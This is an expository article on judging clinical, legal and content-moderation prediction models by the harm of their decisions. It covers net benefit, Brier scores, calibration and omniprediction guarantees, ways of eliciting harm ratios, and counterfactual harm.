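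The curve also shows the damage from poor calibration, because the analyst applies each threshold to the unadjusted scores. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach after recalibration. In the paper's simulated data, 20% of cases are positive, and the scores cluster around 0.6 for positives and 0.4 for negatives. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags nearly everyone and its net benefit is only about 0.01, but recalibration would raise it to about 0.12. A hospital that saw only the first figure might reject a model it could easily have fixed.

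### The Brier score as an average of harms

The *Brier score* rates a whole model by the squared difference between the model's score for each person and that person's outcome (1 if ill, 0 if healthy), averaged over everyone. Lower is better. This is also an average of harms, even though the formula contains no threshold or harm ratio.

Consider an ill person with a score of s, and a deployer who sets the threshold at c. The deployer misses her whenever c is above s, and each miss does harm 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the harm is (1 − s)²/2. The deployer flags a healthy person with the same score whenever c is at or below s, which does harm c each time, and the average is s²/2. In both cases the average harm is half the squared error, so

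average harm over all c = Brier score / 2

Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this result, although they include it in the proof in their appendix. The omission doesn't change which model ranks higher, but it doubles any estimate of harm taken from the Brier score. Millard and colleagues use costs that add up to 2 instead of 1, which makes the average harm equal to the Brier score.

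A *cost curve* plots the harm at each c, before averaging. Each threshold on a model's ROC curve becomes a straight line, and the lowest line at each c shows the harm if the deployer chooses the best threshold. If the deployer instead treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at c, the plot is a *Brier curve*, and the area under it is the Brier score. The gap between the two curves is the harm caused by poor calibration.

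Brier curves and decision curves look very different, since one shows a loss and the other a benefit. But Millard and colleagues prove that

net benefit = base rate − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))

where the Brier loss is the height of the Brier curve at threshold t. At any one threshold, the model with the highest net benefit therefore has the lowest Brier loss. A hospital that knows its harm ratio can use either plot and will choose the same model.

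Net benefit and Brier loss can disagree when you average them over several thresholds. Net benefit fixes the harm of a miss at 1 and increases the harm of a false alarm as the threshold rises. Brier loss keeps the total of the two harms fixed, so one falls as the other rises. An earlier version of the same work, *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025), concluded that differences in Brier loss are comparable across thresholds and differences in net benefit are not. The revised version is more cautious and finds that each approach fits only special cases.

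In decisions about prostate biopsy, the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy both change with age. An older man has fewer years of life to lose from the cancer and a higher risk of complications from the biopsy. Holding the harm of a miss fixed would therefore be wrong, and holding the sum of the two harms fixed would be right only if one grew by exactly as much as the other shrank. An analyst who wants a single figure for patients of all ages has to estimate both harms at each age.

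The ordinary Brier score also gives equal weight to every value of c. Half the weight therefore falls on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 2% on harm ratios of 50 or more. Log loss, the other common metric for probabilities, gives much more weight to both extremes.

### Does the Brier score rank medical tests wrongly?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued that these weights lead to bad medical advice. They imagined a group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have tumour cells in nearby lymph nodes. Missing the spread lets the cancer return, while removing the nodes is a fairly benign operation, so the best thresholds for operating are low. They compared several ways of deciding whom to operate on.

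| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 95% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Test with 50% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Operate on no one | 0.200 | 0 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |

In each pair, the option with the better Brier score has the lower net benefit. The test with the better Brier score misses half of the patients whose cancer has spread. The Brier scores for the two tests were calculated by treating a positive result as a probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which is harsh. But when Assel and colleagues used the actual rates of disease after each result, the less sensitive test still had the better Brier score, 0.117 compared with 0.139.

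The screening example has the same problem. If everyone model A flags gets a score of 15%, everyone model B flags gets 38%, and everyone else gets the actual rate of disease in their group, both models are calibrated. The Brier score is 0.0086 for A and 0.0077 for B. A hospital that chose the model with the lower Brier score would buy B, even if it thought a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

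Researchers have used the Brier score in this way. Assel and colleagues cite a study of Zika infection in which a test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity got a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity. They also cite a fertility study that used Brier scores to choose its models and then recommended those models to help doctors set doses. They have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, and don't object to it in general.

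Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, not the squared error. Their *bounded* Brier score averages harm only over a plausible range, from a to b. The calculation first raises every score below a to a and lowers every score above b to b, because a score outside the range leads to the same action at every threshold inside it. It then takes the Brier score of the adjusted scores, subtracts the Brier score that a perfect model would get after the same adjustment, and divides by 2(b − a) to give the average harm.

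In the lymph node example, with thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average harm is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one. The sensitive test now scores better, as Assel and colleagues thought it should. Flores and colleagues report 0.12 and 0.18, which are too high because of the missing factor of two. Across all eight options, the order by bounded Brier score is almost the same as the order by net benefit at 5%. The exception is operating on everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

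The rows for the prediction models in this reproduction look wrong. The model labelled as well calibrated has a Brier score of 0.17, and the one labelled as underestimating risk has 0.15. If the two models rank patients identically, as they are supposed to, the calibrated one must have the lower Brier score. Assel and colleagues report 0.139 for the calibrated model. These rows are therefore unreliable, but the comparison of the two tests doesn't depend on them.

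Assel and colleagues were right about the Brier score that researchers were using, and the bounded version fixes the fault they found. It requires the analyst to choose a range of plausible thresholds, as a decision curve does. The decision curve is safer when the models' curves cross within that range, because the bounded score is an average and can hide a model's poor performance for some patients. The bounded score is more convenient for comparing dozens of models during development, because it is a single number.

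Even for its original purpose, the Brier score needs a reference point. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* advises comparing models only within the same population and suggests including a baseline that predicts the base rate for everyone. If 1% of people have a disease, this useless baseline scores 0.0099, which looks excellent. In a clinic where 10% have it, the equivalent baseline scores 0.09.

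### A model that is best only where it matters

Flores and colleagues tested the bounded metrics on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but experts disagree about how high the risk should be to justify it. An older standard sets the threshold at 1.66%, other work uses 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. These thresholds imply that failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as treating one who wouldn't.

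They compared two logistic regressions, one with breast density as an input and one without, and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one XGBoost version to use an internal threshold of 2% during training.

| | AUC | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss, 1.66–3% only | Brier score, 1.66–3% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 | 0.000662 |
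| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0415 | 0.0123 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has the worst log loss and Brier score by a wide margin, and only the third-best AUC, so anyone choosing by these usual metrics would have rejected it. But within the range that doctors argue about, it is the best of the four, with a bounded log loss about 20% lower than the others and a bounded Brier score about 18% lower. The researchers found that small changes to the range didn't alter this ranking.

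A model tuned for 2% can be expected to do well around 2%. The example is useful because the ordinary metrics made this improvement look like a clear decline. However, it doesn't establish that doctors should use the model. The comparison includes only the four models, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats offering tamoxifen to every woman or to none, and their AUCs of about 0.6 leave that in doubt.

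### Ignored alarms and treatments that don't work

All these metrics assume that the deployer acts on every flag and on nobody else. If doctors follow up only half of model A's alarms, chosen more or less at random, they find half as many cases and cause half as many needless tests, so at m = 50 the net benefit falls from 0.0080 to 0.0040. Model B's net benefit is 0.0058 if they follow up all of its alarms, so B becomes the better choice once they ignore more than about 28% of A's. That could easily happen, since 85% of A's alarms are false, compared with 62% of B's.

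The metrics also rest on the assumption that the action works as well as the harm ratio implies. The figure of 50 depends on how much better it is to catch a case than to miss it. If the treatment prevents only a fifth of the harm that the service expected, m is 10 rather than 50, and B is the better model. Testing on old records would not reveal this, because sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same whether or not the treatment works.

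The benefit can also vary from patient to patient. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit assumes no important variation apart from differences in preference. Suppose model A finds everyone model B finds, plus 300 people with milder disease, but also raises 3,960 more false alarms. At m = 50, the extra detections are worthwhile only if each of the 300 gains at least 26% as much from treatment as the service assumed.

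## Can a model be good enough for every threshold at once?

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold, and the people who build a model often don't know it. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells one model for diagnosing skin lesions to many clinics, which offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently. There is a serious technical case for judging such a model without specifying a policy, because if its scores are trustworthy in the right sense, each clinic can set its own threshold and do well. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this division of labour for science in 1956.

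### Working out the harm in advance

Suppose a calibrated model gives each of the 100,000 people in the screening example one of three scores. As before, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as m.

| Score | People | Ill | Harm if flagged | Harm if left alone, m = 50 | Harm if left alone, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2,000 | 260 | 1,740 | 13,000 | 2,600 |
| 3% | 18,000 | 540 | 17,460 | 27,000 | 5,400 |
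| 0.25% | 80,000 | 200 | 79,800 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The health service can fill in this table before it learns who is ill, because calibration fixes the number of ill people at each score. To predict the harm of any threshold, it adds the "flagged" figures for the groups at or above the threshold to the "left alone" figures for the groups below. At m = 50 the best threshold is 2%, and the harm is 1,740 + 17,460 + 10,000 = 29,200. At m = 10 the best threshold is 9%, and the harm is 9,140. Each of these thresholds gives the smaller harm in every row, so no other rule that uses only these scores can do better.

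Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call these two properties "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. "No surprises" is useful even to a deployer with a settled policy because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a hospital may never learn what happened to all of its patients.

### The model that gives everyone the same score

The model that gives everybody a score of 1% is also perfectly calibrated, so the service can predict the harm of decisions made from it just as exactly. But its scores are useless for choosing whom to see. With 2,000 appointments, the service would have to pick people at random and would find about 20 cases, compared with 260 using the model with three scores.

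If customers judged a developer only on calibration, the developer could produce something like this on purpose. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that replacing every prediction in a batch with the batch's average gives nearly calibrated scores.

Even if two informative models, A and B, are both calibrated, which of them does less harm still depends on m.

Computer scientists have proposed several guarantees for deployers whose harm ratios the developer doesn't know. They involve different comparisons, and the constant model would satisfy most of them.

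| Guarantee | What the deployer's harm is compared with | Does the constant 1% model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | The harm predicted from the scores, and the harm from other deployers' rules | Yes |
| U-calibration | The harm from acting on the base rate alone | Yes |
| Calibration decision loss | The harm after recalibrating the scores | Yes |
| Omniprediction | The harm from the best rule in a chosen set | Only if no rule in the set beats it |

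### Decision calibration

A model for seven skin diseases gives each patient a list of seven probabilities. Full calibration would require that, among all patients with the same list, the diseases occur in exactly the listed proportions. Even if the model rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, about 8,000 lists are possible, and most would have too few patients to check. The number of lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

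Zhao and colleagues therefore consider only differences that could change a decision. They fix the number of actions, for example two (treating and not treating), and consider every way of assigning harms to combinations of disease and action. A model is *decision calibrated* if the average harm calculated from its predicted probabilities equals the actual average harm, for every such assignment and every decision rule that would be best under some assignment, not necessarily the same one. For a yes-or-no condition, this means that at each threshold the average score of the people flagged must match the share of them who are ill, and likewise for the people not flagged.

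A deployer with any of these harms then knows its average harm in advance, and can't lower it by borrowing the decision rule of another deployer with the same number of actions but different harms. The data needed to check or achieve this grow only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of diseases and the precision required.

The researchers' repair method finds the decision rule under which predictions and outcomes disagree most, shifts the affected patients' probabilities by the average error, and repeats. They tried it on a neural network that classified skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the actual harm was generally much greater than predicted before the repair and almost equal to the prediction afterwards. In a test with 500 random sets of harms and three possible actions, the repair also narrowed the gap between predicted and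 actual harm, but it reduced the harm itself only slightly.

Computing time is another obstacle. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. The smoothed version of the search that Zhao and colleagues used helped with 1,000 image categories, but less than with ten.

### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who announces the chance of rain every day to people with unknown preferences. Each person trusts the forecast and takes the action with the best expected outcome under it. A person's regret is how much worse off they are than if they had acted on the overall frequency of rain every day. The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret that anyone with bounded gains and losses could have.

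A good Brier score doesn't ensure a low U-calibration error, because people with particular preferences can still have large regret. But Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method whose expected total regret grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, whatever the weather does. With 100 times as many forecasts, the regret per forecast falls to a tenth. No method can reduce ordinary calibration error that fast in the worst case.

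The guarantee is easy to meet partly because it only requires doing as well as a constant forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces 25% on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day, with equal numbers of each. Whatever their threshold, people do at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But someone with a threshold of 80% never takes an umbrella, even though it always rains when the forecast is 75%.

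### The worst loss to a decision maker

Hu and Wu compare each person's results with what the same person would have achieved after recalibrating the forecasts. In another of their examples, a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second. The average error is 20 percentage points. Someone with a threshold of 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

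Someone who minds getting wet twice as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing has a threshold of 33%, and she does lose. She takes an umbrella on the "40%" days, with an average harm of 0.8, when leaving it at home would have caused only 0.4. The *calibration decision loss* is the largest average loss of this kind across all possible decisions, with everyone's payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. If it is 0.01, nobody loses more than 1% of that range on average by trusting the forecasts.

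For any set of forecasts, this loss lies between the square of the average calibration error and twice that error. If the average error is 0.1, the worst loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. Hu and Wu also give a daily forecasting method that reduces the worst loss almost as fast as Kleinberg and colleagues' method reduces U-calibration error, so the stronger guarantee needs few extra forecasts.

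### Can a deployer check the guarantee?

A buyer can't measure the calibration decision loss of an arbitrary model. If 1,000 patients all have different scores, each score belongs to one patient, who is either ill or not. The observed rate of illness at every score is therefore 0% or 100%, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly miscalibrated. Adding patients doesn't help if their scores are also new. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated model whose measured loss is at least 1/9, however large the sample.

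Measures that are easier to estimate can miss serious harm. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, start with a population in which 75% of people have the condition and a perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone a score of 75%. If the model instead gives 74.9% to everyone who has the condition and 75.1% to everyone who doesn't, each score changes by only 0.1 percentage points. But a deployer with a threshold of 75% now flags everyone without the condition and no one with it.

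Rossellini and colleagues propose checking ranges of scores instead of single scores. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest total mismatch between scores and outcomes in any range, divided by the size of the whole population. If it is small, no deployer could do much better by adjusting the scores while keeping their order. They think this covers realistic decisions, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

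Bairaktari and colleagues object that this leaves out models whose scores are in the wrong order. They ask deployers to round the scores before acting, so many patients share each score. They then prove a bound on regret compared with any change of actions based on the rounded scores. Cutting the error of their measure to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as much data, compared with about 1,000 times as much for earlier measures that also cover every decision.

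If the scores are miscalibrated, there are theoretical reasons to repair them with *isotonic regression*, a simple method that replaces scores with observed rates but never gives a higher score a lower rate. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of harms at once, its results are nearly as good as those of the best adjustment that preserves the order of the scores. Rossellini and colleagues found a case in which Platt scaling, a popular method that fits an S-shaped curve, remains miscalibrated no matter how much data it has.

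Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these repairs on hate-speech detection, with six models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. But general measures of calibration error predicted very poorly how much a deployer would gain from recalibrating. An estimate of the regret from acting on the original scores instead of recalibrated ones, at the deployer's own threshold, explained 88% of the variation in that gain. A deployer that knows its threshold should therefore evaluate the model at that threshold, even if the model's developer couldn't.

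Retraining a model's last layer generally helped more than recalibration, because retraining can separate posts that had the same score but different chances of being hate speech. None of the calibration checks would detect that such posts shared a score.

### Omniprediction

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) compares the model with a set of rival rules. The deployer chooses the harms after training and makes decisions as if the model's scores were true probabilities. The model is an *omnipredictor* if, for every choice of harms in an agreed family, these decisions are almost as good as those of the best rule in the set for those harms. The constant model fails this test if the set contains a clearly better rule.

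A model trained for one harm ratio often can't meet this standard. In an example adapted from the paper, two blood markers each range from 0.1 to 1, and a patient's chance of illness is the first marker divided by the sum of both. At m = 1, the service should flag everyone whose first marker is at least as high as the second, so the first minus the second works perfectly as a score. One patient has markers of 0.1 and 0.4, which give a 20% chance of illness and a score of −0.3. Another has markers of 0.6 and 1.0, which give a 37.5% chance and a score of −0.4. At m = 2, the service should flag only the second patient, but any cutoff low enough to flag the second also flags the first, and isotonic regression can't reverse their order.

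The original way to build an omnipredictor was *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) sets out and builds on a later proof that needs only two weaker conditions. Both compare the real world with an imagined one in which each person falls ill with exactly the probability that the model gives. The first condition is that acting on the scores does nearly the same harm in both worlds, and the second is that the same is true of every rival rule. Acting on the scores is the best possible policy in the imagined world, so if both conditions hold, no rival can do much better in the real one.

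With an earlier method based on this argument, a developer needed about 1,024 times as much data to halve the permitted gap between the omnipredictor and its best rival. Okoroafor and colleagues reduce that to about four times, the same as when training for a single known harm ratio. Their result also covers a much broader family of harms than the original one.

Their omnipredictor makes some random choices, so a patient could get different scores on different days. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) removes the randomness while still using as little data as multicalibration allows. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to more than two outcomes. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that moving an omnipredictor's scores towards the true probabilities never breaks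 the guarantee, so a developer can improve its model this way without putting existing customers at risk.

Multicalibration is already in commercial use. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's method, which feeds a model's own scores back in as an input, finds groups for which they are wrong, corrects them and repeats until the results stop improving on separate data. In live tests, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another of the company's platforms, log loss improved for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These results show that the method improves predictions at scale, but they don't measure what happened to people after Meta acted on those predictions.

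An omnipredictor is also only guaranteed to do as well as the rivals in its set. If those rivals use only age, it can leave out a blood test that would have halved the number of misses and still meet the definition.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees are about averages over the population that produced the data. Zhao and colleagues warn that a clinic can't turn its supplier's guarantee into a promise to each patient. The guarantee may also fail in a clinic where the disease is more common than in the supplier's data.

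The basic versions also assume that harm depends only on the outcome and the action. Suppose a hospital sets a biopsy threshold of 8% for younger men and 12% for older men, because a younger man loses more years of life to a missed cancer. Of the men who score 10%, half are younger with a 5% risk, and half are older with a 15% risk. The model is calibrated overall, but the hospital offers biopsies to the younger men and not to the older ones, which is wrong for both groups. Calibrating the model within each age group would fix this, provided the developer knew that age mattered.

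The guarantee holds only if the deployer's decisions meet the theory's assumptions. A doctor who sees a score of 10% and also feels a lump is using information that the guarantee doesn't cover. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments can't treat each decision separately, and the calculations can be wrong if the decision itself changes who becomes ill.

Finally, the deployer has to know its harm ratio. Suppose the health service sets m at 10 when its patients would have chosen 50. The calibrated model's three scores are all correct, but the service flags 2,000 people instead of 20,000 and misses 740 cases instead of 200. With m at 50, as the patients would have chosen, the harm rises from 29,200 to 38,740.

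## Who decides how bad each kind of mistake is?

The health service in that example may never have discussed how bad a missed case was. Perhaps someone copied a 9% threshold from another hospital. The threshold still implies a harm ratio of about 10, and it affects patients the same way as if a committee had chosen that ratio.

### The harm ratio behind a threshold

Under the threshold rule from earlier, a hospital that acts at a 10% risk treats one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms. A hospital that leaves its software at the common default of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that anyone who judges criminal sentencing by accuracy likewise assumes that wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release are equally bad.

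Lawyers have traditionally rejected that assumption. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, m is 1/10, and a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 1 / (1 + 1/10), or 91%. Matthew Hale's ratio of five to one implies a threshold of 83%, John Fortescue's twenty to one implies 95%, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides' thousand to one implies 99.9%. In US opinion polls, however, a majority have rated the two errors as equally bad, which would allow a jury to convict when the probability of guilt is 50%.

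Small differences between high thresholds imply large disagreements about how bad each kind of mistake is. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) describes how people use Blackstone's remark to justify a criminal standard of proof between 90% and 99%. A 90% standard implies that a wrongful conviction is as bad as 9 wrongful acquittals, and a 99% standard implies that it is as bad as 99.

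Blackstone's remark could also be about the number of errors. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains why a 91% threshold wouldn't produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though many lawyers have assumed it would. Suppose the evidence against each of 1,000 defendants makes guilt 95% likely. The jury convicts them all, so about 50 innocent people go to prison and no guilty person escapes. If the evidence makes guilt 80% likely in every case, the jury acquits them all and about 800 guilty people go free. The jury uses the same threshold and harm ratio both times. Dividing a deployer's past false alarms by its past misses therefore doesn't give its harm ratio.

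The ratio also depends on the punishment. The same article notes that if a penalty is too severe even for the guilty, a jury should acquit however strong the evidence is.

### Asking people for the ratio

In medicine, a researcher can ask doctors how many biopsies they would be willing to do to find one cancer. A doctor who answers 4 has a threshold of 25% and an m of 3. An answer of 20 implies a threshold of 5% and an m of 19.

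The question has to be about patients who all have the same risk. In the earlier example with three scores, a health service with an m of 50 tested 20,000 people and found 800 cases, or 25 tests per case, although it was willing to do up to 51 tests per case in any one group. A doctor who answered "25" based on the overall result would imply a threshold of 4%, and the service would stop testing the 18,000 people with a score of 3%.

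A doctor's answer is also only a guess at what the patient would want. Health economists try to measure how much outcomes matter to patients in *quality-adjusted life years*, which Sawant and Stensrud mention in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) as a common measure of utility. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. If a patient loses one year of full health from a missed cancer and the equivalent of one week from a needless biopsy, m is 52. Somebody still has to decide what fraction a year with erectile dysfunction is worth, and patients disagree about that.

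Money is a convenient unit for a bank, which loses money from both kinds of mistake. It works less well for crime and imprisonment. Researchers can ask people how much they would pay to avoid a crime, but according to an article in Inquest, the answers are distorted because a rich person can pay more to avoid the same harm. If burglary victims are richer than defendants, a comparison in dollars will make burglary look worse relative to jail than it is.

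The alternative is to ask people to compare the two harms directly, for example by choosing between a month in jail and being the victim of a particular crime. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, used this kind of survey to study the jailing of defendants before trial. They concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

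Their survey has to compare harms that fall on different people, a problem that medicine mostly avoids. A man deciding whether to have a biopsy faces both the risk of a needless procedure and the risk of a missed cancer, so he can weigh one against the other. In a bail decision, a false alarm harms the defendant, while a miss harms a stranger. The survey asks each respondent to imagine both roles so that neither side alone decides, although people who have never been in jail have to guess what it is like.

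### Rating mistakes about hate speech

A social media platform has the same difficulty, since the person whose post is wrongly flagged is usually not the person targeted by a hateful post the platform misses. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked ordinary users to rate both kinds of mistake. They recruited 160 people, 24 for a pilot and 136 for the main survey, and showed them 20 hateful and 20 harmless tweets along with the decisions of an invented platform called SocialNet. SocialNet left some posts alone, moved others far down people's feeds, and sent the rest to a moderator who would check them within 24 hours while they stayed visible.

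Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half used a 100-point scale, and the other half used *magnitude estimation*, in which people can give any positive number and should double it if they feel twice as strongly. The researchers needed ratios between the ratings, which an ordinary five-point agreement scale can't provide. They divided each person's numbers by that person's largest one, multiplied by 100, and made the ratings for disagreement negative.

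| SocialNet's decision | Magnitude estimation | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flags a hateful post | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Correctly leaves a harmless post | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Flags a harmless post (false alarm) | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Leaves a hateful post (miss) | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Sends the post to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |

Participants rated missed hate speech as about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm on the first scale (28.08 / 16.69) and 1.2 times as bad on the second. The researchers conclude the opposite in their discussion, where they cite Blackstone and say that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. Their definitions and figures don't support this, unless the labels in the results are the wrong way round.

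But 1.7 is not the right value of m either, because the harm of a mistake is the difference between making it and deciding correctly. Participants particularly liked it when SocialNet left harmless posts alone. Including the ratings of correct decisions gives

m = (28.08 + 18.15) / (16.69 + 36.32) = 0.87

and the best threshold rises from 37% to 53%. On the 100-point scale m is 1.02. So the same survey can support the view that misses are clearly worse or that the two mistakes are about equally bad, depending on whether the analyst counts the satisfaction people get from correct decisions.

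That choice also determined how much work the moderators would get. When Lammerts and colleagues applied the magnitude estimates to three hate speech models, the best policy was almost always to accept every automatic decision. On these ratings, even a decision with a 50% chance of being right was worth more than sending the post to a moderator. The researchers then set the value of correct decisions to zero, reasoning that users expect them. With that change, the best policy sent 20% to 32% of decisions to moderators, and at least 98% when the posts came from a dataset that the models had not been trained on. The least accurate model (84.5%, against 85.3% for the other two) also became the most valuable on posts from the same dataset as the training data.

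Magnitude estimation gave more consistent answers than the 100-point scale. Its overall agreement was 0.78, compared with 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement was 0.92 about misses but only 0.39 about false alarms. Ratings of false alarms also differed by nationality, language and ethnicity, but the researchers made 30 such comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only 68 people used each scale, so a platform shouldn't treat 0.87 or 1.7 as a precise measure of what users want.

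The ratings also depend on what the platform does with flagged posts. In the pilot, SocialNet removed them, and participants' ratings were less consistent. The researchers thought removal might be too controversial, so they had SocialNet move the posts lower in the feed instead. A platform that deletes posts or bans the people who wrote them would need a new survey.

### Worse outcomes or worse-off people?

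All these methods assume that the harm of a policy depends only on how people end up. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that it also matters whether the action made them worse off. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
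|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

A doctor who considers only survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues think that doctors would favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They define an action's *counterfactual harm* as how much worse off it leaves people, on average, than some default action would have. People who end up better off count as zero in this average. If the default is no treatment, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 deaths per patient for treatment 2. A decision-maker can then multiply this harm by a chosen degree of *harm aversion* and subtract the result from the expected utility, which favours treatment 1 whenever harm aversion is positive.

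The definition doesn't count everyone a treatment kills as harmed. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, but 10 of them are left out because they would have died of the disease anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) objects to this with the case of Batman, who dies of a heart attack when something else would have killed him if it hadn't. Under this counterfactual definition, the heart attack did him no harm. The paper proposes asking instead whether an event caused a person to be worse off than some default level of well-being. In the two-treatment example, *Quantifying Harm* (2022) suggests being cured as the default, since treatments that effective exist. A treatment's probability of harm is then its probability of causing death, which for treatment 2 would presumably be 20%.

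Trials also can't settle how much counterfactual harm a treatment does, because they show how many patients survive with and without it, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways. Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, which is compatible with any counterfactual harm from 0 to 0.2. Even with a perfect trial of each, doctors couldn't tell the treatments apart without knowing how each one works. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a definition that trials can test. Under it, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a lower expected utility, given what the doctor could know about that patient. They think this is closer to modern medical ethics, which judges doctors by whether they took due care.

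Extra weight on counterfactual harm can also lead to strange advice. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider someone who must play with a gun that kills one time in six but can switch to one that kills one time in seven. If the guns are independent, switching would save the player in 6 out of 42 equally likely cases and kill the player in 5. Someone who gives a death caused twice the weight of a life saved gets 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, and should keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil would compare the two chances of survival first and apply the extra weight afterwards, which favours switching. They accept that the extra weight may make sense when the victims differ in some lasting way, such as a genetic condition that makes one snakebite antidote fail.

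Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to bail. Suppose requiring cash bail cuts the share of defendants rearrested from one in six to one in seven. If each defendant's outcomes with and without cash bail are independent, the requirement prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for another 12%. A judge might reasonably object more to the second effect. They also prove that such preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice, provided the preferences cover what could have happened to people as well as what did. The proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't give a hospital a reason to choose a treatment under which more patients die. The judge could also reach the same decision with ordinary expected utility by treating bail itself as a harm.

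Counting the people made better and worse off has another problem. Sawant and Stensrud describe three options for tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak ones. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. The definition by Richens and colleagues avoids this if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then has a single score. Ordinary expected utility also avoids it, but Sawant and Stensrud show that suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three, so someone still has to choose the utilities.

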